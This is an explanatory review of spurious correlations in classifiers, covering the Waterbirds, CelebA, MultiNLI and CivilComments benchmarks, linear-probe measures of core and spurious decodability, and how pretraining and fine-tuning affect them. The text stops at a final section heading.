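# Linear decodability of core and spurious features in pretrained and fine-tuned models, and what it implies for robustness

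## Core features, spurious features and the datasets used to study them

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as the kind of bird in a photograph. If most of the seabirds in its training photographs have water behind them, it can get most labels right by responding to the water. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a neural network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The network's mean accuracy on test images was 98.1%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 74.9%.

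Something goes wrong when the background does not match the bird. The two figures alone do not reveal what.

### The terms, applied to the birds

The core feature is the property of the input that defines the label, such as the bird in Waterbirds. A spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds, correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a spurious feature as one that predicts the label without any causal relation to it. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the label instead, the bird became the spurious feature, and their network did poorly on images where the bird did not match the background.

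The network has two parts. The encoder $e$ turns an image $x$ into a vector $e(x)$, called the representation. The head $h$, a single linear layer, turns that vector into a prediction, so the classifier is $f(x) = h(e(x))$. With two classes, the head computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, and the classifier predicts waterbird or landbird depending on the sign of the result.

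Researchers seldom train the encoder from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues started with ResNet-50, an image network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. This first stage is called pretraining. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, they continued to train the encoder, together with a new head, on the Waterbirds training images. The training set for the task at hand is called the target data.

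For the fine-tuning they used empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training: choose the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong or hesitant prediction on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Nothing in this average distinguishes the bird from the background. Any property that lowers the loss will do.

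A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds has four groups, and the minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, break the usual pattern. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy over all groups, $\min_g \text{Acc}_g(f)$. These terms have hardly changed, and *HSFM* (2026) still uses Waterbirds to explain core features, spurious features and worst-group accuracy.

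In the Waterbirds test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so an unweighted mean accuracy would describe a very different mix of pictures from the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who introduced the dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, as do Kirichenko and colleagues. The minority groups make up 5% of that set, so a classifier that used only the background would score about 95% on the mean and 0% on the worst group. A 25-point shortfall in one minority group lowers the mean by at most one point. A mean of 98.1% is thus weak evidence that a network has learned about birds, but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% is far too high for a network that responds to the background alone.

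The 74.9% figure also depends on training settings. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained ERM networks with worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5% by changing only the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation, while mean accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% with standard settings and 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights. Comparisons between papers therefore deserve suspicion when they rest on a few points of worst-group accuracy.

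### Two causes of a low worst-group score

The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy on new images had classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land. Presumably it had fitted the few mismatched training images one by one, without learning what they share with other pictures of the same kind of bird. This could happen in two quite different ways.

The representation may lack the core feature. The encoder then produces nearly the same vector for a gull in a forest as for a woodpecker in a forest, and no head can separate them. Alternatively, the representation may carry both features, but the head gives the spurious one too much weight.

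A toy example shows the difference. The representation has two entries: $c$, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $s$, which is +1 for water and −1 for land. A head that computes $c + 2s$ labels every matched image correctly and every mismatched image wrongly, since a waterbird on land gets $1 - 2 = -1$. A head that computes $2c + s$ labels every image correctly from the same vectors. Without $c$, the only sensible head follows $s$ and gets the mismatched images wrong again, so a network that lacks the core feature has the same accuracy in every group as the network with the $c + 2s$ head.

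A real encoder may represent the bird only faintly, or only for some species, and a badly weighted head can then make the errors worse. To isolate the head's contribution, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data in which the core and spurious features each occupy one coordinate of the input vector, and many other coordinates contain noise. Because the core feature is present by construction, a linear classifier that misses it does so because of its weights.

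The distinction matters because one problem takes more training to fix than the other. If the encoder doesn't represent the bird, someone has to train a better encoder. If only the head is faulty, training a new head on the old encoder is enough. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, is based on this idea, and they argue that on the usual benchmarks the problem lies mainly in the head. Some earlier work had suggested otherwise. For example, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) constructed synthetic datasets on which networks fail to represent some of the predictive features. Both problems lower group accuracy in the same way, so telling them apart requires measuring the representation itself.

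### The recurring datasets

Most of this literature uses two image datasets and two text datasets. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) lists these four as the popular benchmarks and criticizes each for posing a narrow task whose spurious feature the researcher knows in advance. They are still in use, and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) runs its experiments on three of them. The training counts below come from Izmailov and colleagues.

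| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird or waterbird | land or water background | landbird on land 3,498; landbird on water 184; waterbird on land 56; waterbird on water 1,057 |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | non-blond women 71,629; non-blond men 66,874; blond women 22,880; blond men 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, entailment or neutral | negation word in the second sentence | contradiction 57,498 without, 11,158 with; entailment 67,376 without, 1,521 with; neutral 66,630 without, 1,992 with |
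| CivilComments | toxic or not toxic | mention of an identity group | not toxic 148,186 without, 90,337 with; toxic 12,731 without, 17,784 with |

(Kirichenko and colleagues, in their description of Waterbirds, attach the same four counts to the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues confirm that the 56 are waterbirds on land.)

Waterbirds is the only artificial dataset of the four. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 and pasted them onto scenes from Places. The water backgrounds are ocean or lake, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background. Because they controlled the pasting, they could also make enough mismatched images for testing. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the test set has 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background. Researchers can also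 put the same bird on a different background to see whether the prediction changes, whereas they can't change a person's gender in a CelebA photograph as cleanly.

Some of the labels in Waterbirds are wrong. The original script assigned them by searching for strings in the species names, and "Western" contains "tern". *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, are therefore labeled as waterbirds. Matching whole words instead leaves 2,483 waterbird images out of 11,788. The standard splits contain 2,663, so roughly 7% of the "waterbirds" are mislabeled. The harm is probably modest, because the error is consistent within each species and a network can learn it as it learns other facts about plumage, but 7% is larger than many of the differences that papers report between methods.

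CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person's hair is blond. Women appear in 94% of the blond images, and blond men make up just under 1% of the training set. They are about as rare in the test set, where subtracting the other three groups from the total in *SAGE* leaves 180 images. When blond men are the worst group, each of those images accounts for more than half a percentage point of worst-group accuracy.

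Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The core feature is this logical relation, which is much harder to pinpoint than a bird in an image. Crowdworkers produced the data, and negation words are overrepresented in the contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues count an example as having negation if the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

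CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. Its spurious feature is the mention of a group defined by gender, sexuality, race or religion. Izmailov and colleagues use a coarse version with four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions any of eight identities. Kirichenko and colleagues use sixteen overlapping groups, one for each pairing of an identity with a label, so the worst-group figures from the two papers are not comparable.

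All four datasets are called spurious-correlation benchmarks, but the correlations differ greatly in strength. The first two columns of figures below, calculated from the training counts, give the accuracy of a rule that always outputs the most common label and of the best rule that uses only the spurious feature. The last two columns give the ERM results of Kirichenko and colleagues, who fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the images and BERT, a language model pretrained on books and Wikipedia, on the text.

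| Dataset | Commonest label (%) | Spurious feature alone (%) | ERM, mean (%) | ERM, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8 | 95.0 | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| CelebA | 85.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 46.9 |
| MultiNLI | 33.4 | 38.1 | 82.8 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 55.6 |

On Waterbirds, the background alone is nearly enough to solve the training task. In the CelebA training set, about 24% of the women are blond and only 2% of the men. Since most people of either gender are not blond, predicting from gender alone is no more accurate than always answering "not blond", but gender can still help classify ambiguous images. On MultiNLI, negation helps only in the 7% of examples that contain it.

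A low worst-group score on CelebA or CivilComments may be due in large part to the rarity of the label itself. Izmailov and colleagues gave the two hair colours in CelebA equal weight in training, without using gender, and stopped training when worst-group accuracy on held-out data was highest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 44.0% to 76.8%. Without early stopping, the same reweighting reached only 46.1%, so the rarity of blond hair cannot fully explain the low score.

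Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measure the strength of spurious correlations more formally. They train one network with ERM and another with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. Their score is the logarithm of the likelihood the reweighted network assigns to the worst test group divided by the likelihood the ERM network assigns to it. A high score means that penalizing the use of the spurious feature helps a great deal. CelebA scores 2.39, Waterbirds 1.32, CivilComments 1.00 and MultiNLI −0.15. MultiNLI also fails their test of convergent validity, which requires a benchmark's ranking of methods to be most similar to the rankings from benchmarks with the closest scores. CelebA's high score is harder to interpret, because weighting by group balances hair colour as well as gender. MultiNLI's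 low score agrees with the raw counts, and results on that dataset are a weak basis for general claims about spurious features in language.

Izmailov and colleagues add two datasets whose images look nothing like ImageNet photographs. FMOW contains satellite images labeled with one of 62 types of building or land use. Its spurious feature is the world region, and its groups are defined by region alone. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays labeled for collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and its spurious feature is the chest drain used to treat it.

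## How linear probes measure what a representation contains

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher fits to a frozen representation to predict a chosen property. If a probe can tell waterbirds from landbirds on every background, the representation encodes the type of bird in a form that a linear head could use, even if the network's own head does not use it. A linear probe suits this test because the network's head is also linear, so fitting the probe searches the same set of classifiers that could replace the head.

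Kirichenko and colleagues designed DFR to repair a trained network, but the classifier it fits is also a linear probe for the label. Izmailov and colleagues therefore used the classifier's accuracy as a score for the encoder.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the encoder and run it on held-out data, which played no part in training it. Save the vector that enters the head for each example (2,048 numbers in the case of ResNet-50), and rescale each entry to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
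2. Draw a balanced subset. Keep every example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on each background, so the subset has 4 × 133 = 532 images.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the subset, with an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.
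5. Apply the averaged classifier to the test set, and report its accuracy in the worst group.

With two classes, coded as $y_i = \pm 1$, and rescaled vectors $z_i$, step 3 amounts to solving

$$\min_{w,b}\; \lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right).$$

The sum penalizes wrong predictions and correct ones made with low confidence. The first term penalizes the total size of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero, so most entries of the vector don't affect the probe's predictions. A smaller $C$ makes this penalty stronger relative to the sum. To choose $C$, Kirichenko and colleagues fit the probe on half of the validation data with each of seven values between 0.01 and 1, and keep the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half. They then refit the probe on all of the validation data.

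A representation's core decodability is the worst-group accuracy of a linear probe trained on balanced data to predict the label. To measure spurious decodability, Izmailov and colleagues keep the same groups and settings but train the probe to predict the spurious feature (land or water) instead of the label, and they call the resulting score DFR s-WGA. One score can rise without the other falling. In the toy representation with one entry for the bird and one for the background, both scores are 100% because each probe learns its own weights.

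Using held-out data in step 1 matters. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new head for CelebA on validation images, worst-group accuracy was 88.3%, but it was only 80.7% when they used balanced training images instead. The training set has 1,387 blond men and the validation set only 182, so a lack of examples can't explain the drop. A more likely reason is that the encoder had already fitted the training images, so their vectors were easier to separate than those of new images. A head fitted on balanced training images reached 89.0% when the encoder had been trained without the minority groups, which supports this explanation.

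### Why the probe needs balanced data

Suppose first that a representation contains the background and nothing about the bird. A probe fitted to data with the usual 95% correlation would still get 95% of similar images right, which could be mistaken for evidence that the encoder represents birds. On balanced data, the background doesn't predict the bird, because half of the birds on water are landbirds. Whatever the probe predicts for water backgrounds, its accuracy on one kind of bird equals its error rate on the other, so its worst-group accuracy cannot exceed 50%.

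Measuring worst-group accuracy does not solve the problem either if the probe's training data is unbalanced. Suppose the representation has an entry $c$ that indicates the correct kind of bird in 90% of images, whatever the background, and an entry $s$ that indicates the background perfectly. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the probe's training data, a logistic regression will weight the entries in proportion to their log-odds, which are $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$ for $s$ and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for $c$. Because $s$ has the larger weight, it determines the prediction whenever the two entries disagree. The probe is therefore wrong about every waterbird on land and every landbird on water, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%, even though the kind of bird is decodable with 90% accuracy. A probe fitted to balanced data gives $s$ no weight and is 90% accurate in every group.

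So correlated data can make a representation without the core feature look good and a representation with it look bad.

Balancing removes only the shortcuts that the researcher has labeled. If photographs of blond people in CelebA also differed in style from the other photographs, a probe for hair colour could use that difference in every group. Core decodability therefore strictly means how well a probe can decode the label when one known shortcut no longer predicts it.

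CXR-14 has no known images of healthy patients with a chest drain, so its groups cannot be balanced, and Izmailov and colleagues fit the probe to all of the validation data. They measure the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random sick patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. They compare healthy patients first with sick patients who have a drain and then with sick patients who don't, and report the lower AUC. The second comparison contains no drains, which gives some protection against crediting the probe for detecting them, but the probe still learned from data in which 300 of the 504 sick patients had one. On FMOW, the groups are defined by region and not by label, so balancing gives each region the same weight in the fit, but region still helps predict the label.

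### Reading a score

Random guessing is about 50% accurate for a binary feature, about 33% for the three classes of MultiNLI, and under 2% for the 62 classes of FMOW. An accuracy of 42% is therefore poor on Waterbirds, which has two classes, but respectable on FMOW.

These chance levels apply to accuracy in a single group. The minimum over groups can be lower, partly because the lowest of several noisy numbers tends to fall below their average. A probe's bias toward one answer lowers the minimum more. A probe that ignores the image and answers "waterbird" 70% of the time correctly classifies 70% of waterbirds and 30% of landbirds, so its minimum accuracy is 30%.

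Izmailov and colleagues found that BERT-Large had a core decodability of 34.4% on MultiNLI before any training on that dataset. This is close to chance, but it is the accuracy in the worst of six groups, and the probe may have done much better in the others. When they trained the smaller BERT-Base on MultiNLI with an extreme penalty on large weights, its core decodability was 3.2%, meaning that the probe was almost always wrong on one group. Spurious decodability was near chance, at 53.0%, so the penalty had most likely destroyed most of the representation and left the probe guessing some labels far more than others. The low core score therefore doesn't mean that the representation contained reversed information about the label.

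Accuracy estimates are noisier for small test groups. An accuracy of 89% on the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, and an accuracy of 91% on the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The error bars that Izmailov and colleagues report for their main comparison are standard deviations over three runs, so they don't include the uncertainty from having a limited sample of test images.

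A high probe score on new, balanced data is fairly direct evidence that the representation contains something that separates the classes, but a low score can have causes other than the feature's absence. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether language models have seen benchmark questions in training, calls a negative probing result weak evidence of absence.

A linear probe with fewer training examples than weights can usually fit any labeling of those examples, including a random one. On Waterbirds, the probe has about 500 examples for 2,048 weights. The settings of the fit then determine which of the many perfect solutions it finds. Kirichenko and colleagues found that removing the $\ell_1$ penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. A single fit reached 85% on CelebA, and the average of three reached 88.6%.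 These differences come from the probe, as the same kind of encoder was used throughout.

The $\ell_1$ penalty also favours features that occupy only a few entries of the vector. Rotating the representation to spread the same feature over hundreds of entries would leave the best linear classifier just as good, but the penalized probe would be less likely to find it. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may miss the best linear classifier, and other preprocessing, such as whitening, can produce a different classifier. It is safest to treat the score as an estimated lower bound on how well a linear probe can do.

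Finally, the representation may encode the feature nonlinearly. For example, the label might be +1 when two entries, each +1 or −1, agree, and −1 when they differ. Neither entry alone predicts the label, and no weighted sum classifies all four combinations correctly, but a small neural network does so easily. Fitting a nonlinear probe as well can test for this. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did so for networks trained on artificial sequence tasks, and the low scores stayed low with a probe that had one hidden layer. In one case, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the nonlinear probe 0.525. A nonlinearly encoded feature is of little use for DFR anyway, because the new linear head couldn't decode it.

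### Baselines and control tasks

A high score doesn't show where the decodable information came from. Even an encoder with random weights preserves much of its input, so a probe trained on its outputs may score well. Comparing the score with that of an untrained encoder shows how much training added. The pretrained encoder before fine-tuning is a better baseline for measuring what the target data contributed.

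Kirichenko and colleagues ran a baseline of this kind on Dominoes, a set of artificial images with two stacked halves. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1 and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half is the core feature, which defines the label. It shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the version. They trained an encoder on the top halves alone and then fitted a new head on balanced images with both halves. This head reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles, although the encoder had never seen a core feature in training. A score of 92% for coats and dresses would therefore not be evidence that an encoder had learned about clothes from the target data. For the 7s and 9s, an encoder trained on both halves scored 99% even when the halves were perfectly correlated, so training on both had made the core feature easier to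 decode.

The probe itself may also do some of the work. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this concern for probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representation. Such a probe could simply memorize that "walk" is a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies their method to African languages. One first assigns a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, then relabels the whole corpus accordingly, so that "walk" has the same arbitrary label wherever it appears. A new probe of the same design learns these labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

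$$\text{selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{real task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control task}}.$$

If a probe scores 95% on real labels and 92% on random ones, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to memorize. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective, meaning they had a larger gap between these two scores, than small neural networks with similar part-of-speech accuracy, which is another reason to use linear probes.

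There are good objections to control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has one label in the control task. The control task therefore rewards pure memorization and doesn't resemble the task it is supposed to control for. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier, reached 74.5% on the control task, about 20 points below its accuracy on the real one. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The mistake is to assume that a representation can't contain random labels, when any representation that identifies the word already contains everything needed to look up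 its label.

The same thing could happen with Waterbirds, where the label depends only on the species. A comparable control would divide the 200 species into two random classes. If a probe could decode this division as well as the real one, it would be using information about individual species rather than a general notion of a waterbird. That would hardly matter for robustness to backgrounds, because species is still a property of the bird.

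More recent controls target specific shortcuts that a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position plays the same role here as the background in Waterbirds, and holding it constant serves the same purpose as balancing the groups. *Excess Separability* requires two controls for its probes, one with random labels and one that is the best classifier built from superficial differences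 between the two sets of text.

### How easily a feature can be extracted

Probe accuracy does not show how hard a feature is to extract. Two features may both be decodable with 90% accuracy, one from 50 examples and the other only from 400. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by treating the probe as a way to compress labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. They measure how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

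In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, with $t_1$ labels from $K$ classes, costs $t_1 \log_2 K$ bits, since the receiver knows nothing yet. Both sides then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, and so on until block $S$. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

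where $\theta_i$ are the probe's parameters after the first $t_i$ examples. Labels that the probe predicts confidently and correctly cost little. A feature that the probe picks up early makes most of the blocks cheap.

Without a probe, encoding the labels of the 532 balanced Waterbirds images takes 532 bits. If a probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, each label takes 0.15 bits. A feature that reaches this level after 50 examples needs about 123 bits in total, whereas one that reaches it only after 400 needs about 420, though their final accuracy is the same. Comparing the totals for the bird and the background could show that one is much easier to extract than the other, even when core and spurious decodability are equal.

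Voita and Titov also applied description length to the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang. They deliberately chose a probe with default settings and low selectivity, and they report that description length distinguishes the real task from the control without special tuning. Description length still depends on the family of probes and the order of the examples, so it does not measure the representation alone.

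### Which layer and which token

By default, core and spurious decodability refer to the vector that enters the head. Probing this vector is the right way to test what a new head could achieve, but it may not show what information the encoder contains.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to image and language models at different depths and points within each layer. Probes on the final layer's output were often not the most accurate. For nine language models, probing at a fixed location at 60% of the depth improved average accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the final output. For image models, the best location gained up to 10 points on individual datasets, but this is an upper bound because the researchers chose the location using the test results. These are mean accuracies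 on ordinary classification tasks, and worst-group accuracy may not follow the same pattern.

They also compared probe accuracy before and after fine-tuning. When the task differed substantially from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked in the intermediate layers of the pretrained model but rose steadily towards the final layers after fine-tuning. This is a more serious problem for measurements at the head, because a probe there would show a gain in decodability even if fine-tuning had mainly carried forward information already present in the middle layers. Telling whether fine-tuning added information or carried it forward requires probes at several depths.

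Probing a language model also requires choosing which vectors to use, because the model produces one for every token (a word or piece of a word). The usual BERT classifier uses the vector of a special token at the start of the text. Odonnat and colleagues instead average the vectors of the text's own tokens, leaving out the special ones. Pretraining does not require BERT to encode the logical relation between two sentences in its first vector, so the 34.4% for BERT-Large may understate what the other vectors contain.

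### Current standards

In their survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out six standards for probing studies:

- Report control-task baselines.
- Use the simplest probe that will do, unless there is a reason for a more complex one.
- Test with interventions whether the information affects the model's behaviour.
- Examine the trend across layers as well as the peak.
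- Keep claims about what a representation encodes separate from claims about what the model uses.
- Check that results are stable across random seeds and data splits.

They also recommend probes on random representations as a baseline, and they list "not encoded" among the conclusions that low probe accuracy cannot support.

Izmailov and colleagues meet some of these standards. They use a linear probe, average over ten balanced subsets, and repeat the training three times for their main comparison. But they probe only the input to the head, and they do not use control tasks. The lack of control tasks matters less when they compare two encoders of the same size with the same probe and data, since the probe has the same capacity to memorize in both cases. Probing only one layer matters more, because fine-tuning can change where in the network a feature is easiest to read.

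## Image models before and after training on target data

Fitting the same probe to an encoder before and after fine-tuning can show what fine-tuning adds to its representation. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues did this with image models, fine-tuning 78 on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMOW and 40 on CXR-14. The models ranged from convolutional networks, such as AlexNet from 2012 and ConvNext from 2022, to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Most of the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, or the larger ImageNet-22k, which has about 22,000.

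Every model on a given dataset got the same fine-tuning settings, which worked poorly for some vision transformers. Their scores after fine-tuning are probably too low, so the comparison may understate what fine-tuning can add.

### Core decodability on the four datasets

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning made little difference to most models. The core decodability of ConvNext Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, rose from 94% to 94.3%, equivalent to about two images in a test group of 642. ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, improved more, from 88.2% to 92.9%.

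The 4.7-point gain for ResNet-50 cuts the probe's errors in the worst group by about 40%, from 11.8% to 7.1%. The 92.9% accuracy may be high, though. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 three times in their main comparison of training methods and got an average of 91.1%, which would make the gain 2.9 points.

ResNet-50 and ConvNext Large both do well even without fine-tuning. Group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels, reaches about 91% on Waterbirds with ResNet-50. Training only a new head on Waterbirds comes within three points of that result with ResNet-50 and exceeds it with ConvNext Large.

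On CelebA, the best score was 88.3% without fine-tuning, from ConvNext XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k, and 92.2% after fine-tuning, from ConvNext Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. The 3.9-point difference is between two encoders, so it is not the gain of either one. If blond men are the worst group in both cases, it amounts to seven of 180 photographs. The direction of the effect is much clearer than its size, because core decodability rose for every model on CelebA, FMOW and CXR-14.

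That is unsurprising for satellite images and X-rays, which look little like ImageNet photographs. On FMOW, the best fine-tuned encoder, ConvNext Small, reached 50.6% in the worst region, compared with 41.6% for ResNet-50.

Izmailov and colleagues tracked ERM training epoch by epoch and found that core decodability was close to its final value within five epochs on every dataset. Further training changed it little, even where the extra epochs lowered the network's own worst-group accuracy.

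The probes use only the vector that enters the head, so some of the gain on FMOW and CXR-14 may come from features that were already present in an earlier layer of the pretrained encoder.

### Spurious decodability

Izmailov and colleagues found no sign that fine-tuning on correlated data strengthens the spurious feature in the representation. On Waterbirds and FMOW, spurious decodability rose for some models and fell for others, with no consistent trend. On CelebA it fell for many models, so gender became harder to decode from the representation as the network learned to classify hair. They did not report spurious decodability for CXR-14, whose chest-drain labels cover only sick patients.

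The difference may come from the strength of the correlations. Gender predicts the label much less well in CelebA than the background does in Waterbirds, so training does less to make the encoder keep the facial details that reveal gender. This explanation fits the two datasets, but the experiment did not test it.

Although Waterbirds shows no trend, the background is nearly as easy to decode as the bird type. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned without image augmentation had a spurious decodability of 91.4%, about the same as the core decodability of a ResNet-50 fine-tuned in the usual way.

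### The birds in ImageNet

Izmailov and colleagues point out a confound that limits the Waterbirds result, because many of the Waterbirds species are also classes in ImageNet-22k. An encoder that has learned to tell these species apart has in effect already trained on the task, since it learned the core feature from labeled examples before seeing any target data.

ConvNext Large reached a core decodability of 97.2% on Waterbirds with a second round of pretraining on ImageNet-1k, compared with 94.3% without it. This 2.9-point difference is roughly ten times what fine-tuning on Waterbirds added to the encoder without the extra round.

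Izmailov and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as their main measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining, because a high score may depend much more on ImageNet than on the training method under study. This problem affects CelebA less, and FMOW and CXR-14 hardly at all. Fine-tuning helped every model on those three datasets.

### Removing the background

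A few months earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues had looked for the core feature without fitting a probe. They generated versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and another with the birds on plain grey. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each version with ERM, then tested each network, with its own head, on normal images and on birds against grey.

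| Training images | Worst group, normal images (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matched (balanced) | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% matched | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% matched | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so the background alone was enough to classify every training image. Its worst-group accuracy on normal test images was 38.4%, but when the background was plain grey, it classified birds almost as well as the network trained only on grey-background images.

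Kirichenko and colleagues did not refit the head, so the result shows that the head already gave the bird some weight, not only that the bird was decodable. On normal images, the background outweighed the bird. They also found that the network's output scores for an image are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The toy head $c + 2s$ also adds the two contributions.

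The network probably did not learn much of this from Waterbirds. Its encoder started with ImageNet weights, and a ResNet-50 with those weights has a core decodability of 88.2% before any fine-tuning. The experiment shows that training on perfectly correlated data did not erase the information about the bird, but it does not show that the network would have learned that information from such data alone. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with networks trained from scratch on the artificial Dominoes images, where the answer depends on how hard the core feature is to learn.

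The network in the last row of the table was fine-tuned only on grey backgrounds, so it cannot have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it scored just 75.2% on normal images, barely better than the network trained with the 95% correlation. Scenery missing from the fine-tuning data can apparently lower a network's accuracy even when it has learned no shortcut, so a low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network has learned the correlation. A bird is also easier to recognize on plain grey than in a forest, so the 94% probably overstates how well the network can recognize birds in ordinary pictures.

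### The contribution of pretraining

To separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of the four image datasets from five sets of starting weights. One set was random, and another was pretrained to classify ImageNet-1k using its labels. The other three were pretrained on the ImageNet images without labels, using DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which train the encoder to produce similar vectors for differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same image.

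Pretraining with labels gave the best core decodability overall, and the three methods without labels came close. On Waterbirds and FMOW, the network with random initial weights was not competitive. On CelebA it also did worse than the others, but by a much smaller margin. The amount of target data may be part of the reason: CelebA has about 163,000 training images, FMOW about 77,000 and Waterbirds only 4,795. Hair colour is also an easier thing to learn from scratch than the difference between a gull and a crow. (Pretraining proved just as necessary in their parallel experiment on MultiNLI.)

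DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins are pretrained without species names, so what these encoders learn about birds in pretraining comes from the images alone. Their strong results, though measured after fine-tuning, weaken the explanation that ImageNet pretraining helps only because of its class names. Part of the ImageNet confound remains, because these encoders were pretrained on the same photographs and still have the advantage of exposure to many birds.

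Architecture seems to matter less. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) reported in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* that vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-22k were more robust than common convolutional networks. Their best transformer reached 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with its own head. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.9% with ConvNext Large, a convolutional network with comparable pretraining, and saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

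### Mean accuracy as a guide to core decodability

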